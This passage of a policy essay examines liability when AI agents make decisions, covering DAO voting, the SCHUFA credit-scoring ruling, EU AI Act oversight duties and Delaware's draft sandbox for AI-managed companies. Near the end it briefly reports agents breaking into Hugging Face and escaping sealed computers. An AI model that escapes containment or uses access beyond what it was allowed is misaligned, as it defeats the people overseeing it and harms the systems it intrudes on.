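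Each partner can be liable for all of a partnership's debts. If a DAO owes $10 million and has $4 million, a member with 1 per cent of the tokens could have to pay the remaining $6 million, rather than $60,000, and then try to recover the excess from the other members. Chhabria's ruling depended on participation, and the commission had argued that people who vote their tokens are personally liable. An agent that votes by default might therefore make its owner liable even if the owner has forgotten about it. Some states, including Wyoming, let DAOs register in a form that limits members' liability, which removes much of this risk but again leaves claimants with only the DAO's assets.

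### When advice counts as a decision

European data protection law limits "solely" automated decisions, and a company can try to avoid those limits by calling its model an adviser. Green criticised this loophole, and the EU Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21).

After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the decision was the lender's. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody could give the applicant an explanation, because the agency would not have made the decision and the lender would not know how the score worked. Such decisions are still lawful in some circumstances, such as when the applicant explicitly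 consents, but the applicant can then demand that a person intervene and contest the result themselves.

The Court looked at what lenders do with a score, not at what the agency calls it, but it didn't define what it means to draw "strongly" on one. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment ignored much of the AI's advice, so a judge might find that they did not draw strongly on it. A lender could therefore escape the rule by having its staff overrule the score more often, even if this made its decisions worse.

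The EU AI Act classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A separate article requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

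Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every loan, so a lender could comply while a model decides routine cases. The article's main weakness is that a reviewer who can reverse a decision may never do so. The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list that don't materially influence a decision, but not those that profile individuals, so calling a credit score "advisory" wouldn't exempt it. DAO votes and share trading are not on the list.

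These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Until then, European applicants must rely mainly on the rule from the SCHUFA case and on ordinary lending law.

### Delaware's company without a human manager

Delaware is considering the opposite approach, in which no person manages the business and the law specifies in advance whose money is at risk. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that one of its subcommittees and a group formed by Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez were working on the idea. The draft bill of 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

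An AI agent would manage the AIC "without routine human supervision" and record every action it took. The AIC could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. It would have a single member, who would supply the money and receive the profits. The draft's general rules let an individual be the member, but only an organisation formed in Delaware could take part in the test.

Under the draft, an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) could carry on any lawful business except banking. The draft borrows its definition of banking from a Delaware statute on taking deposits and issuing notes that circulate as money, and that statute does not treat lending as banking. An AIC could therefore apply to make loans, trade shares or manage a DAO's grants, subject to any licences it needed. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial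 Intelligence Companies* (2026) describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering financial services. Members of the subcommittee have named financial technology among the uses they would welcome.

AICs could operate only in a 30-month regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with its own rules. Each test could run for up to 24 months, and the Act would expire 36 months after it became law unless the legislature extended it. A committee with ten voting members, chaired by the Secretary of State, would choose the participants. Applicants could ask the committee to exempt them from specific state rules, though the agency responsible for a rule could refuse. They would still have to obey criminal and consumer protection law.

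An AIC could do business only with other organisations, and would first have to tell them that the test is temporary, that Delaware doesn't endorse it and that the law limits the owner's liability. This disclosure protects suppliers, who can refuse the deal, better than bystanders, who never receive it. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve. Participants would have to show beforehand that they can shut the agent down.

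Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the draft exempts many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee would have to publish a final report, but outsiders could not check it against the agents' logs.

### What the member would have to pay

Owners of ordinary companies usually don't pay the company's debts either. The draft gives an AIC's member the same protection, with exceptions.

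| Situation | Could the member have to pay? |
|---|---|
| The AIC had enough capital when it acted, but can't pay a later claim | Not merely as its owner |
| The AIC had too little capital when it acted | Yes, if a court treats the AIC as the member's agent or instrument |
| The member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law | Yes |
| The member allowed business outside the AIC's stated purpose, and knew or should have known | Yes |
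| The member broke some other law through its own conduct | Yes, under that law |

"Wilful" here also covers violations that the member should have known about, so a member could not always avoid liability by refusing to read the agent's log. But during the test the member would itself be a company, so its owners would not normally be liable for a judgment against it.

To meet the capital requirement, an AIC must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does and pay its debts on time. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set the minimum, which could be $10,000 or $10 million.

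Two of the draft's provisions seem to conflict. One protects the member from the AIC's debts. The other requires the member to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this. Suppose the AIC's assets must exceed its debts by at least $200,000. If an AIC with $500,000 sends $3 million of a client's money to the wrong place, it owes $3 million and needs more than $3.2 million in assets. Read literally, the second provision would make the member add over $2.7 million, which would leave the member with little protection. A court would have to decide which provision prevails, unless the legislature made this clear.

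Proving fraud usually requires showing that someone knew a statement was false, which is difficult with an AI agent because nobody can question it under oath. The draft therefore presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intends consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. This would help claimants, although a model trained on much of the internet could "derive" an enormous number of facts. The presumptions don't extend to the member who owns the AIC, so they help a claimant reach the AIC's money but not the member's.

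The member would also owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care, much like a fiduciary. But under the draft only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so there may be nobody to enforce those duties.

### A place for liability or a shield from it

Patibanda-Sanchez presented the plan with John Nay, the head of Norm Ai, which sells legal and compliance software. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that agents will do business whatever legislators decide. They say a legal identity would give claimants an entity to sue and keep the activity from moving offshore, beyond the reach of any court. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes Patibanda-Sanchez as saying, "We're trying to define where exactly liability lands".

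Their case is strongest for agents that no identifiable firm controls. Otherwise the law can already hold the firm responsible, as it did with Air Canada. Quinn describes a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff. The shop didn't need a new kind of company to open. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that there is no clear party to hold accountable when agents cause harm, but when a firm uses its own agent, that party is the firm.

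The critics can also overstate how much protection is new. An entrepreneur could already form an ordinary limited liability company in Delaware, with no minimum capital, and let an agent run it. An AIC would have to hold a minimum amount, so in that respect it would be safer for its creditors. The important difference is that an ordinary company's human managers can be personally liable for their own wrongdoing, while an AIC's manager has no money or career to lose. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm Fasken, reports the critics' argument that conscience and the fear of dismissal or prison deter people from wrongdoing as much as damages do.

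John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who drafted most of the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive for companies to join. State representative Frank Burns thinks the shield will encourage riskier models. In TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, law professor Andrew Baker expects "an overly generous liability shield" with no well-developed reason for it. Christopher Bruner, another law scholar, told WHYY that there is no overall plan for the harm AI-run companies could cause.

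The state has a financial interest too. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". The draft sets an annual tax of $1,000, so 20,000 AICs would raise that income by about 1 per cent. A small trial would earn almost nothing, but the official who would set the minimum capital and chair the admissions committee also hopes the new form will become popular.

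Norm Ai has more to gain. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the public-private partnership developing the framework as "led by Norm Ai", and Delaware Public Media found that the state paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. Norm Ai's *Building Regulatory AI Agents* promotes software that makes "autonomous compliance determinations". According to The Innovation Attorney, its product encodes the limits of an agent's authority and checks each action against them. Fasken describes almost the same thing as a central requirement for AICs, although the June draft contains no such rule. If Delaware adopts one, Norm Ai would be well placed to sell software for complying with it. The rule could still be a good one, because limits outside the model are among the better protections available, but another organisation should test whether the product works.

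### Congress takes an interest

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, about the state's plan to let AI agents run companies. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that he feared the plan could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions" and let hidden interests use state rules to lock out competitors. He asked the state to provide, by 9 November, documents going back to January 2025, including its internal AI chat logs. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) adds that he warned of federal legislation to restrict state AI initiatives.

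Meyer replied publicly that he would wait for "the political winds" of the election to die down. It is unclear whether he has sent the documents. Democrats then won both houses of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Comer will lose the chair in January. The scrutiny may still continue. The corporate governance scholar Charles Elson predicts in Delaware Public Media's *Money and Politics in Delaware* (2026) that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, will examine Delaware's company law aggressively.

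Support inside the state is also less certain than it was. When legislators backed the sandbox idea, Senator Stephanie Hansen said in a statement on Delaware News that it would put Delaware "ahead of other states". By September, after agents had broken into Hugging Face, she told WHYY that such incidents gave her "a lot of pause". Callahan answers that those agents escaped from sealed computers, which are like a firewall, whereas Delaware's sandbox is a set of rules, like a fire code. The distinction is correct, but the rules rely on logs that the agent writes and on someone being able to stop the agent.

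In late October the full AI Commission still had questions and had not sent the draft to Meyer or the legislature. No one had introduced it by 19 November. Legislators return in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### Capital, insurance or a named person

The AIC is a useful test of whether money can replace a person's approval. Capital does two jobs. It compensates whoever the agent harms, and it gives the owner a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount the owner can lose. Suppose an error costs others L and the owner has K at stake. A reviewer who costs c and catches a share q of the errors is worth paying for, from the owner's point of view, only if

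p·q·min(L, K) > c

where p is the chance of an error. Take the earlier payment of $1,000,000, where a $500 reviewer who caught half of the errors prevented an expected loss of $10,000. If the owner has put only $40,000 into the company, review prevents just $400 of the owner's own losses, and the owner will save the $500. The capital would have to exceed $50,000 before the owner kept the reviewer, and it would need to be $1,000,000 to compensate the victim in full. A minimum that is the same for every AIC would therefore protect people from small agents much better than from large ones.

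Insurance can cover losses larger than the owner's stake, and it gives the insurer a reason to inspect the agent. The insurer can also base the premium on the agent's record. After 300 decisions without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 per cent, so a cautious insurer might charge $10,000 to cover a payment of $1,000,000. After 3,000, the premium would fall to about $1,000. A reviewer would then cost $500 and reduce the premium by the same amount, so the owner could reasonably stop paying for review.

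The Delaware draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it. Fasken asks whether insurance should be mandatory, and whether a parent company should have to guarantee the AIC's debts. An insurance requirement might be hard to meet. RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA* reports 2,369 exclusions of generative AI from American insurance policies by mid-2026, though it gives no source for the figure. Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because clients that rely on the same model may all claim in the same week.

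A more speculative proposal would give the agent something to lose. *How to Count AIs* sets out an argument that AI systems that control companies would need the companies' resources to pursue their goals, and would therefore respond to the threat of damages as a rational owner does. This assumes that the systems have stable goals and that losing money would make those goals harder to achieve. Anyone relying on the argument would first have to show both. Even then, the profits in an AIC belong to the member.

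Because a machine doesn't fear punishment, it can help to make a named person responsible for what it does. British regulators can fine or ban a bank's senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, even if someone else made the decision. Garfield.Law's named solicitors have a similar role. Such a person doesn't have to approve each case but has a strong reason to plant test errors, lower a limit or switch the agent off. They need the authority to do those things, because otherwise the firm has only chosen someone to blame. Delaware's draft requires each AIC's owner to provide a human contact for the state, but doesn't make that person liable.

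These arrangements work best together, since insurance can repay a large loss that a manager rarely could, but it doesn't put anyone's career at risk. If a DAO lets an agent approve $10,000 grants, it could reasonably replace human approval of each grant with a named delegate who can stop the agent and a fund that covers its mistakes. These arrangements are a poorer substitute for human approval when money can't repair the harm. A family that loses a house because a model wrongly refused its loan may receive damages years later. If the family lives in the EU, it may also have the right to ask a person to review the refusal, which insurance can't provide.
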